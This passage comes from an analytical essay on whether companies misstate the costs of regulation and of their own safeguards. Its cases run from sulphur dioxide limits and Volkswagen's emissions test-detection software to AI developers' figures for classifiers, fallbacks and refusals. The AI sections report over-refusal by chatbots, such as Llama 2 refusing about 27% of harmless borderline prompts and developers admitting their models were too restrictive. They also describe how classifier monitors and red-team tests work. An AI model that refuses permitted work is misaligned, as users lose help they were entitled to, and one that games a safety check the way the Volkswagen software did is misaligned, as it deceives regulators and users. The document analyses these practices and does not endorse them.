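Sulphur dioxide is the most cited example. Under the 1990 law, a power station needed an allowance for each ton it emitted and could buy allowances from others. Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting emissions ran as high as $1,500 a ton. Harrington and colleagues report that an allowance cost $75 in 1997 and about $150, a tenth of the highest industry estimate, when they were writing.

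The EPA's own forecast was much more accurate. It expected the first phase to cost between $700 million and $1.5 billion a year, and Fraas and colleagues cite two studies that put the actual cost in 1995 and 1996 at about $700 million to $900 million. But these figures are annual totals, whereas industry's $1,500 was a price per ton and the top of a range. The price of an allowance reflects the cost of cutting one more ton, which can be low even when firms have already spent heavily on scrubbers. Cheaper rail transport also brought low-sulphur coal to power stations that would have burned it without the law. Industry's highest estimate was far too high, but the tenfold gap exaggerates the error.

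In 1974 OSHA reduced the permitted exposure to vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make plastic, from 500 parts per million to 1. The Society of the Plastics Industry had said none of its members could operate under the standard government scientists proposed, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, a collection on a campaign website. The society challenged the final rule in court and lost. Environmental Law Reporter (1975) noted that the judges hardly examined whether industry could comply.

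Firms met OSHA's vinyl chloride standard within 18 months. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a survey in which firms reported spending $228 million to $278 million to comply. OSHA had published no forecast, but its technical consultant had expected a cost of about $1 billion. Production capacity shrank only modestly, and within a year one company was selling a new process that lowered workers' exposure and made polyvinyl chloride (PVC) more efficiently.

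Industry's prediction of ruin was wrong about the rule that OSHA adopted, but it may have been less wrong about the rule under discussion at the time. Hooker Chemical said it could not keep its plants running with "no detectable level" of the gas, a stricter limit than 1 part per million. OSHA's consultant, who had no obvious reason to oppose the rule, also overestimated the cost by a factor of about four, so most of that error probably came from failing to foresee how firms would adapt.

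Better evidence of strategy comes from firms that describe the same rule differently to different people. Arros and Brownlee report James Coleman's study of what oil companies said about the EPA's renewable fuel standard. The companies stressed its cost and economic danger when speaking to regulators, but told shareholders that it was an ordinary cost of doing business. Ethanol producers, who stood to gain from the standard, told both audiences much the same thing. We would expect this pattern if firms fit their statements to their interests.

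It doesn't show which of the oil companies' statements was false. The EPA probably underestimated the cost of that standard, so the companies' warnings to regulators may have been closer to the truth than their reassurance to shareholders.

### The dispute over the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act would impose requirements such as documentation, data checks and human oversight on "high-risk" AI systems, for example those that employers use to screen job applicants. That July, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. He took his data from a study that another think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), had helped write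 for the Commission.

Laurer, Renda and Yeung of CEPS replied in September 2021, in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, that Mueller had misused their figures. Their study had put the cost of compliance at up to 17% of what a company invests in a high-risk system, assuming the company was doing none of the required work already. The Commission's working assumption was that 5 to 15% of AI systems would count as high-risk. If high-risk systems account for a tenth of AI spending, an estimate of €31 billion that applied the 17% to all AI spending would fall to about €3 billion, and lower if some companies already did part of the work.

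Both think tanks had sponsors with an interest in the answer. The Center for Data Innovation belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which lists large technology companies among its supporters. The Commission, which wanted the law, paid for the original study, and CEPS also collects membership fees from companies. None of this shows that a sponsor influenced a figure. CEPS has the better case on the arithmetic, because a duty that applies to some systems should not raise the cost of all of them. Like OSHA with asbestos, Mueller overestimated how much activity the rule would affect. Outsiders could find the error because both sides had published their assumptions.

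Even the CEPS figures were forecasts. They covered paperwork, testing and oversight, but not what Europe would lose if developers withheld some uses of AI altogether.

### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, build in a way to shut a model down and accept liability for some serious harms. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in August that the bill would threaten the growth of California's AI industry, slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Meta argued that it would discourage developers from releasing models for anyone to download and modify, because developers might be liable for what others did with those models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, calling it a threat to start-ups.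 The final bill's main duties covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and modified versions on which a developer had spent more than $10 million, so few start-ups would have faced them directly.

Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill. After legislators made many of them, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs and that a company like his could manage the burden.

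Developers gave very different accounts of the same bill, but they may have expected different costs. Meta gave away its models, so liability for other people's uses would have affected it more than a company that kept control of its own. Anthropic already had a written safety policy of the kind the bill would have required. Most of the predictions were about innovation and people leaving, which are much harder to check than a sum of money. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so nobody will learn what it would have cost. Simpson mentions this as a general gap in the record, because researchers can only test forecasts for rules that governments adopted. The studies therefore leave out any exaggerated forecasts that helped to defeat a rule.

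A milder law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. Anthropic supported it, saying it would write into law what leading developers were already doing. A company that wanted its rivals to bear costs it had already paid would have reason to support such a law. Harrington and colleagues suggest that DuPont may have had a similar interest in the CFC phase-out, because it held patents on several substitutes. But a company that sincerely wanted safer AI would also have supported SB 53, and no public evidence shows which motive mattered more.

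SB 53 has not visibly held the industry back so far. Anthropic's revenue has grown rapidly, but that doesn't show that compliance was cheap, and no developer appears to have published what it spent. The additional cost was probably small for the several large developers that had published safety frameworks before the law required them. SB 53's record can't show whether the warnings about SB 1047 were right, because SB 1047 would have demanded much more.

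### When a developer loosens its own rules

Developers also cite the risk of falling behind competitors when they change their own policies. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause the training or release of more dangerous models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

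Anthropic defended this mainly on safety grounds. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do research on the most advanced models. It also argued that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, and that governments had not introduced the rules that would have bound everyone. It replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish plans for improving its safeguards and regular reports on the risks of its models.

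These reasons are serious, because a pause by one company prevents little harm if customers can buy an equally dangerous model elsewhere. But Anthropic also had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and its argument depends on how far a pause would put it behind them. It gave no estimate, and outsiders cannot make a good one because the company never carried out such a pause.

Unlike a firm lobbying against regulation, Anthropic could act without persuading a legislator. It also gave up a promise that had helped its reputation for caution. That is some evidence that it really expected a pause to harm it, though it doesn't show how much, or whether it worried mainly about losing revenue or losing influence over safety.

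### How far the older record transfers

In most of the older cases, firms paid for equipment and went on selling the same product, as a power station does after installing a scrubber. The nearest AI equivalents are compliance costs, such as the cost of testing models, writing reports and running safety classifiers. Engineers can probably make these tasks cheaper with practice, so the older cases are a reason to doubt a high forecast that assumes today's methods will never improve.

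Withholding a capability is different because the developer stops selling part of the product. Better engineering may reduce the number of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks by mistake, but the developer still loses the business it meant to turn away.

Product bans are a closer comparison, and their cost depends heavily on substitutes. When the EPA banned the pesticide dinoseb in 1986, it expected peanut farmers to lose about $70 million in the first year. It then let many of them use paraquat, which worked better for the money, and they saved about $400,000 a year. The EPA made the opposite mistake with aldicarb, another pesticide. Harrington and colleagues found that the replacements were far less effective than the agency had predicted, and it later allowed aldicarb again in some places.

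When one AI developer restricts a capability, its customers may switch to a rival's model. If that model is just as good, the customers lose little, but the developer loses the sales and could truthfully report a large cost. If a law applied the same restriction to every developer, customers could not get the capability elsewhere, so no developer would lose sales to a rival over it. A developer's losses from acting alone are therefore a poor guide to what a law would cost it.

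The older studies also leave out most indirect costs, such as lost investment and innovation. Harrington and colleagues excluded them because they could not measure such costs for individual rules. OpenAI and Meta were warning about these indirect costs, so the finding that firms often spend less than expected on compliance cannot show that they exaggerated.

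## Do developers understate costs when they sell a restricted product as safe?

A company buying an AI system usually wants it to be both capable and safe. If the safeguards make the system worse at some tasks, the seller has to explain the trade-off, and the easiest thing to say is that the safeguards barely affect performance. Competition makes this claim more tempting. If one developer honestly reports that its safeguards lower a benchmark score by 3 points, and a rival with identical safeguards reports no loss, a buyer who can't check either figure will probably choose the rival.

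A developer's claim that a safeguard costs little can mislead even when the figure is correct. The cost may be low because the safeguard is weak, for instance if the developer has set it to block only the most blatant requests. A low cost is good news only if the same version of the safeguard also works. The best-documented case of a company hiding this trade-off comes from the car industry.

### Volkswagen's "clean diesel"

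From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States as clean, economical and pleasant to drive. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and contribute to smog, and American limits on these emissions were strict. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges and accepted a statement of facts. According to that statement, supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the limits and attract enough American buyers, so their staff wrote software to cheat the emissions test.

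The EPA described the software in a notice of violation dated 18 September 2015, which covered about 482,000 cars. The software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It could detect an official test because the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. It ran the emission controls in full during the test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

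Running the controls all the time would have put more stress on the exhaust system than Volkswagen's engineers had designed it for. Around 2012, parts of that system began to fail in some cars, and the engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road. They responded by making the software better at detecting whether a car was on a road or in a laboratory.

The regulator tested the car with its controls fully on, but drivers used it with the controls turned down. The test results and the drivers' impressions were both accurate, but the carmaker deceived people by presenting the two configurations as the same car. An AI developer could create a similar false impression by measuring safety with its classifiers on and performance with them off. Both scores would be accurate, but no customer could buy a system that achieved both.

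### What developers have published about their safeguards

Several developers have made public claims about what users lose because of a safeguard. The table leaves out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose figure outsiders have tested.

| Developer and safeguard | Reported cost | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, limit on the length of Bing chats (February 2023) | About 1% of chats had 50 or more messages | Shorter chats that the limit also cut off |
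| Meta, safety training for Llama 2 (July 2023) | Wrong refusals of fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary prompts, but of about 27% of borderline ones | How often real users send borderline prompts |
| Anthropic, first constitutional classifiers (2025) | 0.38 percentage points more refusals; 23.7% more computing | The cost of earlier refusal training |
| Google, safeguards in Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Change in unjustified refusals since Gemini 2.5 Pro | Any comparison with an unrestricted model |
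| Anthropic, second constitutional classifiers (2026) | Refusals on 0.05% of traffic; about 1% more computing | Users who had already given up asking |
| OpenAI, rerouting of cyber requests from GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | An expectation that few users would notice an effect | Any number, and the loss from getting a weaker model's answer |

The oldest claim concerns Bing's chatbot, which Microsoft launched in February 2023. In long conversations it sometimes wrote hostile messages or told users it loved them. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to 5 exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. The company said that the vast majority of people found what they wanted within 5 exchanges, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

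The 1% figure doesn't measure how many conversations the new limit would cut short. A conversation of 20 messages each way is not among the 1%, yet the limit would have ended it after a quarter of its length. The relevant figure was the share of conversations with more than 5 exchanges, but Microsoft gave no number for that, only the words "vast majority". Four days later it raised the limits to 6 and 60, explaining that many users had asked for longer chats. By June they stood at 30 and 300. Microsoft's staff may have used the 1% figure because it was what they had available in a hurried week. The quick relaxation suggests that the limit mattered more to users than the figure implied, although Microsoft had also had time to improve the chatbot's behaviour.

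Meta's paper on Llama 2, a model it released for download, is more informative because it includes an unflattering result. The researchers trained versions of the model on increasing amounts of safety data. Even the version trained on the most safety data rarely refused ordinary requests. But it refused about 27% of roughly 200 harmless prompts that the researchers wrote to sound dangerous, such as a request for the recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of sweet.

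Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, a short document on the model's tests and limits, compares the model's unjustified refusals with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had safeguards of its own. If each model wrongly refused 5% of harmless requests, the reported change would be zero, even though the newer model's safeguards would still block one harmless request in twenty. Customers deciding whether to upgrade need this comparison, but it doesn't show how many harmless requests the safeguards block in total.

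### Anthropic's two generations of classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for a safeguard of this kind. In Sharma and colleagues' first paper on constitutional classifiers, however, the volunteer test and the small increase in refusals come from different versions of the system. Volunteers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats the safeguards on nearly all forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing to be practical. The increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals came from a later version, which the researchers tested mainly with automated attacks.

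The researchers explain this openly, and building a strict prototype before a usable version is sensible. Still, anyone who quotes the 3,000 hours beside the 0.38 points is combining the prototype's safety with the usable version's cost. Volkswagen's customers had the same false impression, but the company had deliberately created it.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described the second generation in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The original system ran its classifiers on everything, while the new one runs a check that takes little compute on every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that takes more. The first check uses the model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway while writing its answer. Refusals on live traffic fell to 0.05%, and Anthropic put the extra compute at about 1%.

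The paper's abstract mentions a fortyfold reduction in computation, measured against an intermediate design rather than the 2025 classifiers. Compared with those classifiers, the added computation fell from 23.7% to about 1%, a roughly 24-fold reduction, which is still very large. It looks like the kind of improvement that made power station scrubbers cheaper than forecast, and it is a reason not to assume that a very low reported figure must be false.

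A refusal rate on live traffic can also fall because refused users leave. Suppose that 1,000 of a million daily requests trigger a classifier, a rate of 0.1%. If the people who send half of those 1,000 requests leave for a rival product because of the refusals, the rate drops to about 0.05%. The safeguard then looks half as disruptive, although it has driven customers away. There is no evidence that this explains Anthropic's improvement, but a rate from live traffic can't rule it out. Anthropic could rule it out by running both generations on the same stored set of requests.

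### When a safeguard answers instead of refusing

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026 and treated it as highly capable in cybersecurity. When OpenAI's monitoring flagged a request as a possible cyber risk, the company sent it to GPT-5.2, an older model. OpenAI told developers it expected this rerouting to affect a very small share of users, and it let security professionals apply for access without rerouting.

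This kind of fallback is better for the user than a refusal, but it makes the lost performance harder to detect. A test that counts refusals will record none, because every request gets an answer. The average loss is the share of requests that OpenAI reroutes multiplied by the difference between the two models' scores on those requests. If OpenAI reroutes 2% of requests and the older model scores 15 points lower on them, the average loss is 0.3 points. For a programmer whose requests trigger the monitoring half the time, the same gap produces an average loss of 7.5 points.

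Some users soon complained that OpenAI had rerouted ordinary programming work without telling them, and the company acknowledged that it had flagged too many people. A user who doesn't know about the switch may conclude that the new model is disappointing. OpenAI's original statement was a prediction, and the overflagging looks like an honest error in a new system. But a phrase such as "a very small share" is hard to prove wrong, since it could mean 0.1% of users or 3%.

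### Low figures as an argument against regulation

A low cost figure can also help a developer that wants to avoid regulation, though such developers usually benefit from high figures. If good safeguards cost almost nothing, developers have little reason not to adopt them voluntarily, so a law may seem unnecessary.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that AI safety practices can change future law, as lobbying does. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between using technology to avoid an existing law, as file-sharing networks tried to do with copyright, and trying to change what the law will be, usually by lobbying. When a company publishes tests of its models and promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability, it presents itself as the technical authority. Legislators may then leave the matter to voluntary standards that the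 industry controls.

Yew and Judge support this with what companies have told governments. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that privacy technology would make it difficult to meet some of the draft AI Act's requirements on access to data. In 2023 OpenAI urged the US government to focus on developing tests for AI models. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the science of such testing was so young that California should not legislate too prescriptively too early. Yew and Judge argue that a measure can protect the public and also reduce the pressure for a law. They do not claim that the safeguards are ineffective or that the companies' stated reasons are false.

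Their argument is about the safeguards, not their cost, but a low cost would strengthen the case for leaving companies alone. However, a legislator can reply that if a safeguard costs almost nothing, making it compulsory will do no harm. A developer opposed to regulation therefore has to add that the compulsory version would cost much more than the voluntary one.

That may sometimes be true. If a law passed early in 2025 had required the kind of classifiers Anthropic had just described, it might have fixed the extra computing at about 24%. A better design a year later needed about 1%. A law that set the level of protection and let developers choose the method would have avoided this problem. So this is a much stronger argument against detailed rules than against regulation in general.

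Industries that oppose a rule have more often paid for high cost estimates than low ones. Yew and Judge mention that American chicken and meat producers funded research that concluded proposed rules would cost them more than $1 billion over five years. So far, no AI developer appears to have cited a specific low figure as a reason for rejecting a specific law, though the incentive to do so is plausible.

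### What Anthropic tells investors and customers

Arros and Brownlee described how oil companies stressed the cost of a fuel rule to regulators and played it down to shareholders. Readers can use Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 to look for a similar gap between what an AI developer tells investors and what it tells customers. OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the company plans to delay its listing until 2027.

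On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that the law requires it to balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. It also warns that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors that do without them, Yeni Şafak reports. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a passage saying that the company may have to withdraw, retrain or modify models after release "at significant expense". Nolan reports a warning, in connection with Anthropic's dispute with the US government over military and surveillance uses, that customers may demand extra protections in their contracts.

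Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft. Anthropic told investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Although the pause was a security measure and did not limit what the model could do, it is a rare case of a developer disclosing how much time a precaution took.

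Companies have a legal reason to take these warnings seriously, because investors can sue over false or missing information in a prospectus. But a company may pay heavily for omitting a danger and will seldom pay anything for mentioning one that never materialises. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many risks. Anthropic's warning that safety could slow it down is therefore weak evidence that it expects to lose much.

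A company selling shares also wants to look like a good investment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the lawyers' caution and the wish to sell shares had opposite effects on the filing.

The clearest comparison between the two audiences concerns data retention. In June 2026 Anthropic told customers that it would keep their questions to its most capable models, and the answers, for at least 30 days, which helps it detect misuse. Many banks, hospitals and law firms had arrangements under which Anthropic kept none of this data. They could stay with older models or turn retention on for the parts of their business that would use the new ones. Although retention was a condition of use and not a limit on the models themselves, a firm that could not accept it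 could not use the new models.

Customers objected. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, predicted that Anthropic would change its position because "they'll see it in the revenue". Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the rule a big unforced error because OpenAI and other rivals still offered to keep no customer data. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced a system for detecting misuse without storing customers' text.

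Anthropic gave way at the start of September, announcing in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that customers would be able to keep the data on storage they controlled. Until that was ready, eligible customers could use the new models with no retention. Anthropic presented the change as developed with more than 100 customers, and as a way to combine full privacy with strong protection against misuse. Its later terms acknowledge that retention is difficult for organisations with certain privacy or legal obligations.

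Customers heard mainly about a solution, while investors got a discussion of the problem in the risk factors, on page 49 according to Mowshowitz. The two accounts are consistent, since a company normally tells customers what it has fixed and investors what might still go wrong, but the difference in emphasis matters to someone who reads only one.

### Why the accounts cannot settle the question

Levie's prediction is hard to test, even though the retention rule was in force for about two months of the third quarter. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45%, but the slowdown could have other causes. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July, and growth of 145% was unlikely to last anyway.

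The filing's figures on customer loyalty don't help answer this question either. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%. Customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, counting those who left as spending nothing.

A developer can report a rate like that even if it lost a lot of revenue because of a safeguard. Suppose 100 customers spent $1 million each last year. Ten leave because of the safeguard, and the other 90 increase their spending to $10 million each. The group's total rises from $100 million to $900 million, so the developer reports a rate of 900%. If the ten had stayed and grown like the rest, the total would have been $1 billion. The safeguard therefore cost the developer a tenth of its potential revenue from this group. The rate also leaves out companies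 that the safeguard kept from becoming customers.

Anthropic already has records of which customers had zero-retention arrangements, so it could compare how their spending changed after June with the change among similar customers without them. The comparison would be imperfect, because banks and hospitals differ from other customers, but it would be much more informative than the total.

### Developers who admit that a safeguard is too strict

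Developers sometimes volunteer that restrictions have made their products less useful. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said its earlier models had often refused requests unnecessarily. The month before, Google had paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people after it produced historically absurd ones. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, wrote that the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and had refused some harmless requests. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to protect people with mental health problems, and that this had made it less useful to many others.

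These statements count against the idea that developers always play down such costs. But each came when the company was replacing the restricted product, repairing it or promising to loosen it, and admitting that an old model was too cautious is a good way to sell a new one. Figures that a developer publishes while it still wants people to accept the safeguard are stronger evidence of candour. Examples include Meta's 27% on borderline prompts and the 23.7% extra computing that Sharma and colleagues reported. Both appeared in research papers, where readers expect to see drawbacks and few customers look.

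Fear of exposure gives developers another reason to be honest. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two days after the EPA's notice, and its chief executive resigned that week. The company later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, plus much larger sums to buy back and repair cars. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, sued it separately over the "clean diesel" campaign. The FTC could in principle bring a similar case against an AI developer that advertised a false figure for its safeguards.

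But the threat is weaker for AI developers. Volkswagen broke a numerical limit, and anyone with the right instruments could check this. No law limits restriction costs or requires developers to report them, and outsiders usually lack the unrestricted model they would need to prove a figure wrong. Customers will notice refusals in their own work, but a developer can reply that their work is unusual.

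No public AI case shows that a developer knowingly understated a restriction's cost. Microsoft's 1%, OpenAI's "very small share" and Google's comparison with an older model all made a restriction look mild, but haste, optimism or an ordinary choice of measure could explain each.

Even in Volkswagen's case, the first outside measurements did not prove intent. Researchers at West Virginia University drove two diesel Volkswagens and a diesel BMW on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that the Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the legal limit, while the BMW mostly met it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that achieved little. It admitted cheating more than a year after the study, when regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without a better explanation.

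## What did outside testers find when they checked one developer's figure?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5, and stated that its safeguards would affect users in under 5% of sessions. Within days, several organisations that test AI models published their own figures, which ranged from 2% to about 35% of tasks.

### One model, two products

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards, goes to a small number of vetted partners, at first organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 is for the general public. Classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead.

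Anthropic's own apps use this fallback automatically and notify the user. Programmers who connect their software directly to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have turned the fallback on.

In its launch post, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the other sessions Fable 5's performance was "effectively the same" as Mythos 5's. The post was published on release day, so the figure came from early data, not ordinary public use. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes catch harmless requests, which it had accepted in order to release the model sooner. It said that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8.

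The low figure doesn't seem to come from a weak safeguard. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the classifiers, and in more than 1,000 hours none of them found a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

### Anthropic's own comparison

Mythos 5 can serve as the comparison model for Fable 5. The summary table in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has about 30 results, but only four tests have scores for both models. Fable 5 came within half a point of Mythos 5 on two sets of programming problems and a test of operating a computer. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks in a command-line window, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts.

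That loss of 3.7 points is larger than one would expect. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the whole test, 5.3 points below Mythos 5. If the diverted attempts had been typical, handing a fifth of all attempts to Opus 4.8 would have lowered the score by about 1.1 points (0.209 × 5.3). Chance may explain part of the difference, since the test has only 89 tasks, with five attempts at each. The classifiers may also have diverted the tasks on which Mythos 5 had the biggest lead, or changing models partway through an attempt may itself lower the score.

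For the tests most likely to trigger the classifiers, Anthropic mostly gave scores for Mythos 5 alone. One is ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form. Anthropic explained that the cybersecurity classifiers block this kind of task. The table also has no Fable 5 score for BioMysteryBench, a biology test.

Readers can still estimate the loss, because a model that always falls back to Opus 4.8 should score about as well as Opus 4.8. On BioMysteryBench's hard questions, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%, so complete fallback would lower the score by about 6 points. On ProgramBench, it would lower the score by about 5. The loss would be much larger on developing software exploits, where Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is far ahead, but the restriction is meant to prevent that work.

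### The outside results

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release, with access from Anthropic, and published the results on launch day. Fable 5 came first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests at the time, with 64.9 points. But about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, involved a fallback.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports so many refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity, that Vals AI turned on the fallback for its tests. Agents' Last Exam consists of long professional tasks from 55 branches of industry. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the exam, says a group at the University of California, Berkeley, is one of the exam's two leaders.

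| Test | How often the safeguards intervened | Fable 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early use | Under 5% of sessions | None given |
| Anthropic, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% of attempts | 84.3%, against 88.0% for Mythos 5 |
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks | 64.9 points, with fallback |
| Artificial Analysis, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 9% of tasks | 53%, with fallback |
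| Artificial Analysis, GDPval-AA (office and professional work) | 2% of tasks | 1932 on a rating scale, with fallback |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks | 22.8% on unaffected tasks, 17.6% on diverted ones |
| Vals AI, overall index | No rate given | 75.14% with fallback, 74.92% if refusals count as failures |
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | No rate given | 93.18% with fallback, 55.56% if refusals count as failures |

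Artificial Analysis published its own figures, and Vals AI's page gives the overall score with fallback as 75.15%, 0.01 points higher than in the table. The other Vals AI scores and all the Agents' Last Exam results come second-hand from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. The same article reports that the ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its verified tests because Anthropic's new rule on keeping customers' data would have exposed the foundation's secret questions.

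### Why the figures can all be true

These results neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's 5%, which is a share of user sessions that only Anthropic can see. The testers counted benchmark tasks instead. Many benchmarks consist of difficult science questions, while most users probably never ask about viruses or software vulnerabilities. Artificial Analysis found fallbacks in 9% of tasks on Humanity's Last Exam but only 2% on office and professional work. One session can also contain many requests, so a rate per session isn't directly comparable to a rate per task.

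The 5% also hides large differences between users, as the average did in the earlier example of the biologist. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic had at least warned biologists of this in its launch post.

Vals AI gave Fable 5 two scores on GPQA Diamond, which apply to customers with different settings. Fable 5 ranked second when the testers accepted fallback answers from Opus 4.8, but 94th when they counted every refusal as a failure. A wrong fallback answer counts as a failure either way, so the whole difference between the scores comes from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly. The classifiers must therefore have stopped at least 37.6% of the questions. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index score by only 0.22 points, so few of the tasks in the index can have depended on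 Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's own score for Mythos 5 on GPQA Diamond was 94.1%. Compared with that score, customers with the fallback turned on lost about 1 point, which could be chance, and customers without it lost more than 38. The loss with the fallback was small partly because the test is too easy to show much difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, the fallback model. Anthropic considers the test saturated and plans to stop using it. A biologist working on an unsolved problem might lose much more when Opus 4.8 takes over.

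Some testers left out refused tasks. Tessl, a company that sells tools for programmers, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks, and Fable 5 scored 92.9 to Opus 4.8's 92.0. Tessl had excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If each of those counted as zero, Fable 5's average would fall to about 90.3, probably below Opus 4.8's.

A fallback can also cost money. Fable 5's listed price is twice that of Opus 4.8, and The Decoder notes that rerouted requests still count towards the bill. The scores in the table don't include this cost.

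### Were the diverted tasks harder?

On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those on which Opus 4.8 took over. These rates come from different sets of tasks, so the 5.2-point difference doesn't show how much the restriction lowered performance. The diverted tasks included science questions flagged by the classifiers, which may have been harder or easier than the rest. Long tasks also give a classifier more chances to intervene and a model more chances to fail. To measure the restriction's effect, the testers would have needed Mythos 5's pass rate on the diverted tasks.

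OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can serve as a rough check on whether the diverted tasks were harder than the others. It appears to have passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 24.0% of all the tasks, so the diverted tasks were no harder for it. If the same was true for Fable 5, most of the 5.2 points came from the change of model. But the two models may be good at different things.

The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. If Opus 4.8 took over on 35% of the tasks and every task counted equally, the overall pass rate would be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%. The article gives 22.0%, which would be right if only about 15% of tasks were diverted. The organisers may have weighted the tasks or left some of the refused ones out of the average.

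The gap between the two groups can be large, as results for a later model show. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) covers the version that Anthropic released in September. On the SRE Bench test, a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The overall score was 22.90%, or 10.69% if all 195 assisted tasks count as failures. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%), while only 32 of the 195 assisted tasks succeeded (16%).

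That gap of about 25 points is probably not due only to the weaker fallback models. One of the two, Claude Opus 5, scored only 3 points below Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index in September. The diverted tasks were probably also harder, in which case attributing the whole gap to the restriction would overstate how much it lowered performance.

### Weaker answers without notice

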